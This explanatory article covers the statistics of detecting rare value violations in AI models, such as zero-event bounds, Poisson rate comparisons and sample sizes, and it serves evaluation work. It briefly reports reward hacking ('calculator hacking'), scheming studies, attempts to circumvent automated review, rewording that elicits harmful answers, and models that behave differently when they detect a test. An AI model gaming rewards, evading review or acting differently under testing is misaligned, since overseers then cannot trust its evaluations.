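# Detecting changes in rare value violations in AI models

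## The problem of a rare failure that becomes less rare

Companies that build AI language models set rules for how the models should behave, such as refusing to help with harmful requests and not deceiving users. A response that breaks one of these rules is a value violation. Developers often update their models, and any update can change the rate of violations. Before a release, they usually run the new version on a set of test prompts and have a judge (a person or, more often, another model) label each response. A response counts as a failure if the judge labels it as containing the violation under study. Developers then compare the new version's number of failures with the old version's.

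This works well enough when failures are common. But suppose a model complies with a harmful request in one of every 1,000 responses in ordinary use, and in five of every 1,000 after an update. The developer tests each version on 500 prompts drawn from ordinary use, with one response to each. The expected number of failures is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 for the old version and 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 for the new one. The actual counts vary around these averages by nearly as much as the averages differ.

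The binomial distribution describes the scatter. If each of *n* responses fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of exactly *k* failures is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* responses fail. For the two versions it gives:

| Failures in 500 responses | Old version (1 in 1,000) | New version (5 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
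| 0 | 60.6% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 13.4% |
| 5 or more | under 0.1% | 10.8% |

The chance of a tie is 13.4%, found by multiplying the two versions' probabilities for each possible failure count and adding the products. The old version shows more failures than the new one in another 5.5% of comparisons. The developer would therefore see no change or an apparent improvement nearly one time in five, even though the new version fails five times as often.

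### Why such rates matter

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. If each message got one response and the example's failure rates held for all of them, the old version would fail about 2.6 million times a day and the new one about 13.1 million times. The volume is probably higher now. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

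One in 1,000 is a high rate for a violation measured over all traffic, however. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards), in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses in real use. That is about a third of the example's lower rate. Much rarer failures still turn up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query will produce one a day on average if it answers a million queries a day. (The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%; some days have none and others have two or three.)

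Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

### The statistics of small counts

When *n* is large and *p* is small, the Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well and is easier to work with. The probability of *k* failures is then approximately e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!, where λ = *np* is the expected count. The formula depends on *n* and *p* only through λ, so a test of 500 responses at five failures per 1,000 has practically the same spread of results as a test of 50,000 responses at five per 100,000. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of λ, so the typical error is 10% for an expected count of 100 failures and 50% for an expected count of four. Precision is therefore limited by the number of failures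 observed, and responses without failures do little to improve it.

A confidence interval expresses this imprecision as a range of rates. Suppose the new version produces two failures in 500, its most likely result. The best estimate is four per 1,000, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14.4 per 1,000. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals constructed this way would contain the true rate. This interval contains both the old rate and the new one, so the result is compatible with no change.

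To compare two versions, analysts often calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions had the same failure rate. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, which caps the rate of false alarms at 5%. In the example, no failures for the old version and five for the new give a two-sided p-value of 0.062 under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, even though it looks like strong evidence that the new version is worse. The new version would need six failures, against none for the old, to reach significance.

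Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change has occurred. With 500 responses per version, Fisher's test has about 2.7% power to detect the fivefold increase. A developer who finds "no significant difference" has learned almost nothing, since that result would be about 97% likely even if the violation rate had risen fivefold. Power depends on the sample size, the size of the change, the variance of the results and the accepted rate of false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises calculating power before commissioning an evaluation. Here, adequate power would require thousands of responses from each version.

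Small tests can also produce false alarms. *Phantom Gains* (2026) gives an example from self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The test used 50 harmful requests, each put to the model four times, and measured the change in the share of requests refused. Three runs of the same test on the same stored models gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. The second was statistically significant, so anyone who had done only that run could have reported that self-training erodes safety. The paper concludes that any change is smaller than roughly eleven points, which is consistent with either no effect or a fairly serious one.

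The size of a change can be measured as an absolute difference or as a rate ratio, which is the new rate divided by the old. In the running example, the absolute difference is four failures per 1,000 responses, or 0.4 percentage points, and the ratio is 5. A move from 50.0% to 50.4% has the same absolute difference but a ratio of 1.008, and few people would think the model had changed. Multiplying the absolute difference by traffic gives the number of additional failures, which is 10.5 million a day at the 2025 volume. When the starting rate is low, the ratio is a better measure of how far the model's behaviour has shifted, but it can't be used to estimate harm unless the starting rate is known.

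### What the rate is a rate of

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model's failure rate is not a fixed property of the model, because changing how testers elicit, sample or score the responses changes the rate even when the model stays the same. For this section, it is enough to define the rate in terms of four things: a model, a population of prompts, the settings under which the model generates text, and a judge. When the model, settings and judge are fixed, each prompt *x* has a prompt-level failure probability *p*(*x*), the chance that a response sampled for that prompt is a failure. The failure rate is the average of *p*(*x*) over the population of prompts. The deployment rate is the same average over prompts as they occur in real use.

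The failure rate can vary widely depending on which prompts are counted. If one prompt in 50 is a harmful request and all the failures occur on those, the old version's rate is one per 1,000 over all traffic and 50 per 1,000 over harmful requests. A test of 500 responses from each version to harmful requests would then yield 25 failures for the old version and 125 for the new, a difference that is easy to detect. But this test measures the failure rate on harmful requests, which still has to be related to the rate users experience.

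Generation settings matter because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response each time. At a temperature of 1.0, the system draws each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so responses vary and improbable ones occasionally appear.

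The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests grades each response at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given the same rate or a higher one. Williams and colleagues describe their published rates as outputs of fixed grading procedures, which may be imperfect. A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate more as true failures get rarer. A comparison of two versions has to use the same prompts, settings and judge, or the difference between their rates may have nothing to do with the update.

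### Rare prompts and rare responses

A model that fails on average once in 1,000 responses could, at one extreme, fail every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, or, at the other, have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it responds to any prompt. Sampling one response per prompt can't distinguish these cases, because in both, a test of 500 prompts has a 39% chance of finding at least one failure.

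The two cases give different results once the developer samples each prompt repeatedly. Suppose the old version answers each of the 500 prompts 20 times, for 10,000 responses. If the failures belong to a few bad prompts, the extra responses add no information. The set still has a 61% chance of containing no bad prompt and producing a clean result, and any failures come in blocks of 20. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would be equally informative, remains 500. If the failures are spread evenly over all prompts, the effective sample size is the full 10,000, and the chance of a clean result drops below one in 20,000. Real test sets fall somewhere between. The 200 observations in *Phantom Gains*, four for each of 50 requests, were less informative than 200 independent ones to the extent that some requests were reliably harder to refuse than others.

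Angell and colleagues found that testing one response per query can miss most of the queries that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small open-weight models 313 plainly harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any "jailbreak" (wording designed to get round a model's safety training). With one greedy response per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries, or five of the 313. When they sampled 10,000 responses per query at temperature 1.0, the share of queries with at least one harmful response rose to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, ten points lower. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

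The 74% is the share of queries that failed at least once in 10,000 attempts, so it could be high even if Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate per response were very low. A query with a failure probability of only one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in that many attempts. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would put 63% of the queries in the group even if the model never failed. If the judge was sound, the experiment does show that a refusal on one attempt is poor evidence that a prompt's failure probability is zero, which matters on a service where many people ask much the same thing.

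Rewording a request can also make a rare failure common. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times, without trying to make it more effective, and estimated the failure probability of each version. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but a test set with only the original wording would have recorded the request as safe.

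Jones and colleagues distinguish two quantities. The first is the fraction of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which measures how common reliably bad prompts are. The second is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* queries gets a single response, equal to 1 − ∏(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ)), which can grow large even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. Similarly, the rise from one to five failures per 1,000 after an update might mean that four more prompts in every 1,000 now fail reliably. In that case, the developer needs to test more prompts to detect the change. It might instead mean that every prompt has become slightly riskier, so sampling more responses to the same prompts would be enough.

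There are four main ways to measure such a change. The first two are counting failures on representative traffic and monitoring the model after release. Finding enough failures this way takes very large samples or exposes real users to them. The third is testing on prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures, then weighting the results to match real use. The fourth is altering the model or its sampling so that failures become frequent, then calculating how often they would occur without the change. The last two need far fewer responses, but their estimates for ordinary use depend on a calculation that may be wrong.

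## What a test with no failures can and cannot show

Testers looking for a rare violation often find no failures, and most 500-prompt tests of the old version in the running example would have this result. The observed rate is then zero, but the true rate is unlikely to be zero because the model samples its words at random. The usual textbook confidence interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is not useful here, because the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper on clinical studies, warns that the common approximate methods fail in this case.

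### The zero-event bound

A clean test does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If each response fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises, so at some value of *p* a clean result would have been only 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the zero-event bound at 95% confidence:

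*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes roughly 4.61/*n*.

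| Responses, all clean | Exact 95% bound | 3/*n* | Exact 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 1.52% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.153% |
| 300,000 | 0.000999% | 0.001% | 0.00154% |

For 500 clean responses, the 95% bound is about six per 1,000, which is above both rates in the running example. A developer would need 598 clean responses to rule out a rate of five per 1,000, and 2,995 to rule out one per 1,000. A model is likely to produce that many clean responses only if its true failure rate is well below the rate being ruled out. For an 80% chance of producing 2,995 responses without a failure, it would need a true rate of about one in 13,400.

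### Bayesian versions, and the first failure

The 95% isn't the probability that this particular model's rate lies below the bound. To get that probability, an analyst has to start with a prior, a distribution describing what they believed about the rate before the test, and update it with the result.

The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After *n* clean responses, its 95% bound is about 3/(*n* + 1), practically the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1. A clean test eliminates the high end, leaving a distribution concentrated near zero and a lower bound. The approximate 95% upper bounds for large *n* are:

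| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, without a prior | 3.00/*n* | 4.74/*n* |
| Uniform prior | 3.00/*n* | 4.74/*n* |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.92/*n* | 3.91/*n* |

With 3,000 responses, one failure therefore raises the exact bound from 0.100% to 0.158% and rules out a rate of zero. *First time seeing a rare event* gives a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n* after one failure, under the Jeffreys prior. A clean result and a single failure differ less than they may appear to in a safety report.

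Winkler and colleagues rework an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand that closely resembles a model update. Radiologists know that an established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would be 78% if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, and 28% if it were five times as risky.

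The bound depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior lowers it from 1.8% to about 1.1%, and priors that put even more weight near 0 and 1 can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues argue that such priors, which statisticians often call "noninformative", should not be called that when the count is zero. They prefer a prior that reflects actual knowledge. In their example, the prior's mean equals the old agent's risk, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times the old agent's. With that prior, the bound after 167 patients with no events is 0.11%.

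That low figure depends heavily on the prior. The distribution they fitted puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, before any patient has received the new agent. Someone who merely expected the two agents to be similar would not be that confident the risk was so low. A developer could use the same kind of prior for a model update, arguing that most updates change little, but the reassuring bound would then come largely from that belief.

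Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their own estimate of one in 14,000 gives 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate looks cautious but makes the disorder seem less likely. A developer would make the same mistake by using an upper bound on a judge's false-alarm rate to decide whether a flagged response was a real violation.

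### Published zeros

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites several published results for rare failures, including one from a 2025 study on training models not to scheme, or covertly pursue unintended aims. In that study, Schoen and colleagues found no "misgrading", the failure under test, in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs) of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. This puts the misgrading rate below 0.107%, or one in 935, at 95% confidence, and below one in 608 at 99%. A test of this size would have a 37% chance of missing a failure as common as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, which occurs in 35.2 per 100,000 responses.

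OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model made no attempts (0.0%) to circumvent an automatic review. That percentage doesn't give an upper bound on the rate without the number of samples, because zero attempts in 300 samples allows a rate of 1%, while zero in 300,000 allows only 0.001%. The system card for OpenAI's earlier o1 model reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, which gives a 95% interval of 0.145% to 0.198%. The interval has a lower bound above zero, which a test with no failures can't provide.

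Developers rarely publish enough information for readers to do the calculation. Kaur reviewed nine model reports from 2023 to 2025 and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

Tests before and after an update can easily both come back clean even if the failure rate has changed. Each clean result sets only an upper limit on a rate, so the ratio between the two rates could be anything. Suppose a model fails twice in every 100,000 responses and an update raises this to ten. A developer who tests each version on 2,800 responses will get two clean results 71% of the time. If the rate rises from *p* to 5*p*, the chance of two clean tests of *n* responses each is about e^(−6*np*), which is above 5% whenever *p* is below roughly 1/(2*n*). For tests of 500 responses, that threshold is one in 1,000, the old version's rate in the running example.

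Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that they fine-tuned to write code for comparing secret tokens safely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 rollouts from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contains no failures, so comparing two such samples could not show whether the fine-tuning had worked. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts to confirm by direct counting that it had.

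### The precedent of ultra-reliable software

Engineers met the same difficulty with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

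Butler and Finelli examined two ways round this. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Applied to data from six programs, this method still needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to find the last bug that had to go. Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, let the versions vote, and multiply their failure probabilities together. But multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. (A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a safety filter is making the same assumption.)

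Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no prior view of its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). It has an even chance of lasting as long again. To be 50% sure of a billion further hours without failure, the observer needs a billion hours of failure-free running already. The uniform prior gives almost the same result for a language model. After 3,000 clean responses, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is one half, and the chance for the next million is 0.3%. (The Jeffreys prior gives 71% and about 5%.)

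Strong prior confidence would fill the gap, but it needs its own evidence. A developer's record of harmless updates could provide some. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no view of it, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine harmless updates, there would still be a one in eleven chance that the tenth does harm, even if it is the same kind of update as the others. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a long clean record before a change gives limited assurance afterwards. This matters more for language models because one round of training can alter a model's responses to every prompt.

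The pessimism about testing time applies only partly to language models. Butler and Finelli assume a system that handles ten inputs a second and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. They calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at the same speed, would need only 16 days to reach the same standard. Language models are closer to this slower system, because developers count failures per response and can run many copies at once. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million responses with no failures, which developers can collect in a reasonable time if they have the money.

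Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, accept that cheaper computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. What such tests can show is then limited by how much we can trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct. For a language model, the oracle is the judge. If the judge misses half of all violations, the true zero-event bound is twice the calculated one, however many responses the developer collects. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can establish, although others had attributed one to them.

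### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur measures the value of a clean result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at an elevated failure rate *p*₁ divided by its probability at an acceptable rate *p*₀. For *n* clean responses, the ratio is [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*. An observer multiplies their odds on the elevated rate before the test by this ratio to get their odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way.

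AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a run through all 520 prompts with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, meaning it is 77% as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. A clean run is much more informative when the candidate rates are high enough that failures would be expected. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so a clean run is nearly 14 times as probable at the lower rate.

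Kaur compares this with the evidence from one observed failure, measuring both in bits (the size of the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). When the higher rate is 1%, both results favor the lower rate, but the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure in the same test. A single failure favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. When the higher rate is 0.1%, one failure favors the higher rate and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean run. The two results carry equal amounts of evidence when the higher rate is about 0.133%.

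Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to derive an "evidential ceiling", the most that any one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. The strongest evidence of safety is a clean result, meaning one with no failures. If *p*₁ is the elevated rate, *r* is the acceptable rate divided by *p*₁, and τ is the likelihood ratio the result has to reach, the number of clean trials needed is about −ln τ/(*p*₁(1 − *r*)). In Kaur's example, the budget is 100,000 trials, the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, and the result must at least halve the odds that the rate is elevated. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, no clean result within that budget is strong enough.

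Halving the odds is a weak requirement when the stakes are high. Kaur shows how to set the requirement by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean responses if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

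Kaur then compared the sizes of eight public evaluation suites with requirements of this kind. The exact formulas give these figures for the five whose sizes Kaur discusses:

| Suite | Prompts | 95% bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run at a 1% rate | Chance of a clean run at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
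| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. None is large enough for this to hold at a failure rate of 0.1%. Telling two versions apart is harder, and none of the eight has 80% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The audit calculates these results from the number of prompts in each suite, using the same assumed failure rates for all of them. Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench contains multiple-choice questions.

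### How firm the boundary is

The weak result for AdvBench depends on which two rates the developer wants to tell apart. For the two rates in the running example, a run of 520 prompts with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.12, meaning it is about eight times as probable at the lower rate. If the developer already knows the old rate from earlier counts, this is fairly good evidence against a fivefold rise. But if both rates are ten times lower, the ratio is 0.81, and the developer again has almost no evidence.

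The budget of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. With ten million clean responses, the boundary would fall to about 1.4 in ten million. Kaur's formula requires the trials to be approximately independent. Related prompts make a clean result more probable than the formula predicts, which raises the boundary.

The formula also assumes a fixed scoring rule. If the judge also flags borderline responses, the recorded rate may become high enough to measure with a test of feasible size. But that rate covers a wider category of responses, and it may not change when the rate of serious violations does.

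A better way to move the boundary is to use a test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks as they go. It succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence, if the violation rate were 0.001 for an unsafe model and 0.0005 for an acceptable one. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, even five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that. Testers therefore have to measure how often the procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and at least put an upper limit on how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. They must also count each campaign as one trial,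 however many prompts it contains. Enriched test sets and amplification work in a similar way, by making failures more frequent per trial.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability doesn't show that the capability is absent, because testers can't know whether they got the model's best performance. A larger sample can't solve this problem. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

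The objection is weaker for violations in ordinary use than for hidden capabilities, because the developer knows the settings in which the model will run and can test it in those settings. It remains serious when users devise new attacks, or when models recognise a test and behave differently during it. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one cautious strategy whenever it detects a test, everything the developer observes depends on that strategy. Thousands more clean responses would then provide little evidence about how the model behaves when it detects no test.

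## How many responses it takes to compare two rare rates

If neither version fails during testing, the results put no limit on the ratio between their failure rates, so a developer needs failures from at least one version to compare the rates. The strength of the evidence for a change depends mainly on how the failures divide between the versions.

### The conditional test

Suppose a developer samples the same number of responses from each version and finds five failures in total. If the update changed nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from either version. The chance that all five come from the new version is (1/2)^5, or 3.1%. A two-sided test also counts the chance that all five come from the old version, so the p-value is 0.063. With six failures, all from the new version, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031.

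Statisticians call this the conditional test, because it takes the total number of failures as given. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, credit it to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski. To derive it, let the old version's count be Poisson with mean *a* and the new version's count be Poisson with mean *b*. The total is then Poisson with mean *a* + *b*. Dividing the probability of *x* new failures and *t* − *x* old ones by the probability of *t* failures in total gives:

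C(*t*, *x*) × [*b*/(*a* + *b*)]^*x* × [*a*/(*a* + *b*)]^(*t* − *x*)

This is a binomial distribution with *t* trials. If the samples are the same size and the rate has not changed, *a* = *b* and the probability on each trial is one half. The number of responses cancels out, so five failures from one version and none from the other are the same evidence of a change whether each version gave 500 or 500,000 responses.

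With 3,000 responses per version, the expected counts in the running example are 3 and 15. If those are the actual counts, the p-value is twice the chance of 15 or more heads in 18 fair coin tosses, which is 2 × (816 + 153 + 18 + 1)/262,144 = 0.0075.

Fisher's exact test also fixes the total number of failures, but it treats them as drawn without replacement from a finite set of responses. At low rates this makes almost no difference. The score test divides the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum and compares the result with a normal distribution. It gives noticeably smaller p-values:

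| Failures, old against new | Responses per version | Conditional test | Fisher's exact test | Score test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 4 | 500 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.046 |
| 0 against 5 | 500 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.025 |
| 0 against 6 | 500 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 3 against 15 | 3,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0047 |

The conditional test is conservative, with a false alarm rate below the nominal 5%. With five or fewer failures in total, it can't reach significance, however the failures are split between the two versions. If the versions have equal rates and the expected total is five failures, the conditional test gives a false alarm 0.9% of the time and the score test 4.6%. The 4.6% is an average over the possible totals. When exactly four failures occur, the score test gives a false alarm 12.5% of the time, because that is how often all four come from the same version.

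The problem shrinks slowly as counts rise. In *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, Gu, Ng and colleagues simulated comparisons with expected counts between 11 and 60. When the setup was equivalent to comparing equal rates in equal samples, the conditional test's false-alarm rate was at most 4% in two-thirds of the settings. A simple correction, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It kept the false-alarm rate close to 5% in these simulations, and it halves the p-value for counts of 0 against 5 to 0.031.

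Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose a more powerful alternative, the E-test. It estimates a common rate from the pooled counts and calculates how often two samples at that rate would differ by at least as many standard errors as the observed samples did. In their first example, taken from Przyborowski and Wilenski, a buyer finds three weed seeds in a sample of clover seed, and a sample taken before shipping had none. The conditional test gives a p-value of 0.25 and the E-test gives 0.088. For counts of 0 and 5, the E-test gives 0.020. Its false-alarm rate occasionally exceeds 5%, but only slightly.

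Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, conclude that no single method has all the desirable properties. A developer should at least choose the test before seeing the counts, since the p-value for 0 against 5 can range from 0.020 to 0.063 depending on the test. A conservative test is less likely to blame a harmless update but misses more harmful ones, so it isn't necessarily the cautious choice. A developer who decides beforehand to look only for increases can use a one-sided test, which halves the conditional p-value.

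### An interval for the rate ratio

The conditional test also gives a confidence interval for the rate ratio *R*. With equal samples, the new version's expected share of the failures is *q* = *R*/(1 + *R*), so *R* = *q*/(1 − *q*). The developer calculates an exact binomial interval for *q* and converts its two ends to values of *R*. If the old version fails 3 times and the new version 15 times, the observed share is 0.83 and the 95% interval for *q* runs from 0.586 to 0.964, so the interval for *R* runs from 1.4 to 27. This is strong evidence that the rate increased, but the size of the increase remains very uncertain.

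When the old version has no failures, the interval has no upper limit, because the old rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. The lower limit is still useful. It is 1.18 for 0 failures against 6 and 0.92 for 0 against 5, so the interval excludes 1 only in the first case, which matches the test.

A common approximation uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is about √(1/*x*₀ + 1/*x*₁), where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the old and new counts. For 3 against 15, the interval runs from 1.4 to 17, and its upper end is well below the exact one. The logarithm is undefined when a count is zero, so Gu and colleagues replace the zero with 0.5. For 0 against 6, the interval then runs from 0.67 to 215. It includes 1 even though the exact interval doesn't, and its upper end depends on the arbitrary choice of 0.5.

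Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models. They find that normal approximations give intervals that are too narrow, while Fisher's test gives intervals that are too wide. They start with a uniform prior for each version's rate, update both on the data, and calculate the difference or the odds ratio, which is nearly equal to the rate ratio when failures are rare. If the old version fails 0 times and the new one 5 times in large samples, this method gives a 98.4% probability that the new version is worse and a 95% interval for the ratio from 1.2 to about 240. Using the Jeffreys prior instead raises the upper end to about 11,000. They checked their intervals mainly on simulated models with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, using at most 100 questions, so good average performance in those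 checks doesn't guarantee good performance at one failure in 1,000.

### Sample sizes on two scales

To have 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the expected difference must be about 2.80 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 gives the estimate an 80% chance of passing it. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the old and new rates. When both are small, the number of responses needed from each version is:

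- on the difference scale, *n* = 7.85 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁)/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²
- on the log-ratio scale, *n* = 7.85 × (1/*p*₀ + 1/*p*₁)/[ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)]²

For rates of 0.001 and 0.005, the two formulas give 2,943 and 3,636. They differ because both assume a normally distributed estimate, while the old version's expected count is only about three. A count that small has a skewed distribution, and its logarithm is skewed in the opposite direction. The test behind the second formula also has little power when the old count is very low. If the old version has no failures and 0.5 is substituted for the zero, the new version needs nine failures for the difference to be significant.

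An exact calculation avoids the approximation by adding up the probabilities, under the assumed rates, of every pair of counts that would be significant in the chosen test. The conditional test needs about 3,100 responses per version to reach 80% power, and the score test needs about 2,700. With the conditional test, 2,943 responses give 78% power and 3,636 give 87%. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) describes the same trade-off. Sample sizes based on the conditional test guarantee the intended power but are larger than necessary, while those based on the normal approximation may give slightly less power than intended.

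The difference and log scales give closer results for smaller changes, because detecting them takes more failures. The table shows the two results as a range, along with the number of failures expected under the difference-scale formula.

| Rate ratio | Expected failures, old and new | Old rate 1 in 1,000 | Old rate 1 in 10,000 | Old rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 and 47 | 23,500–24,500 | 235,000–245,000 | 2.35–2.45 million |
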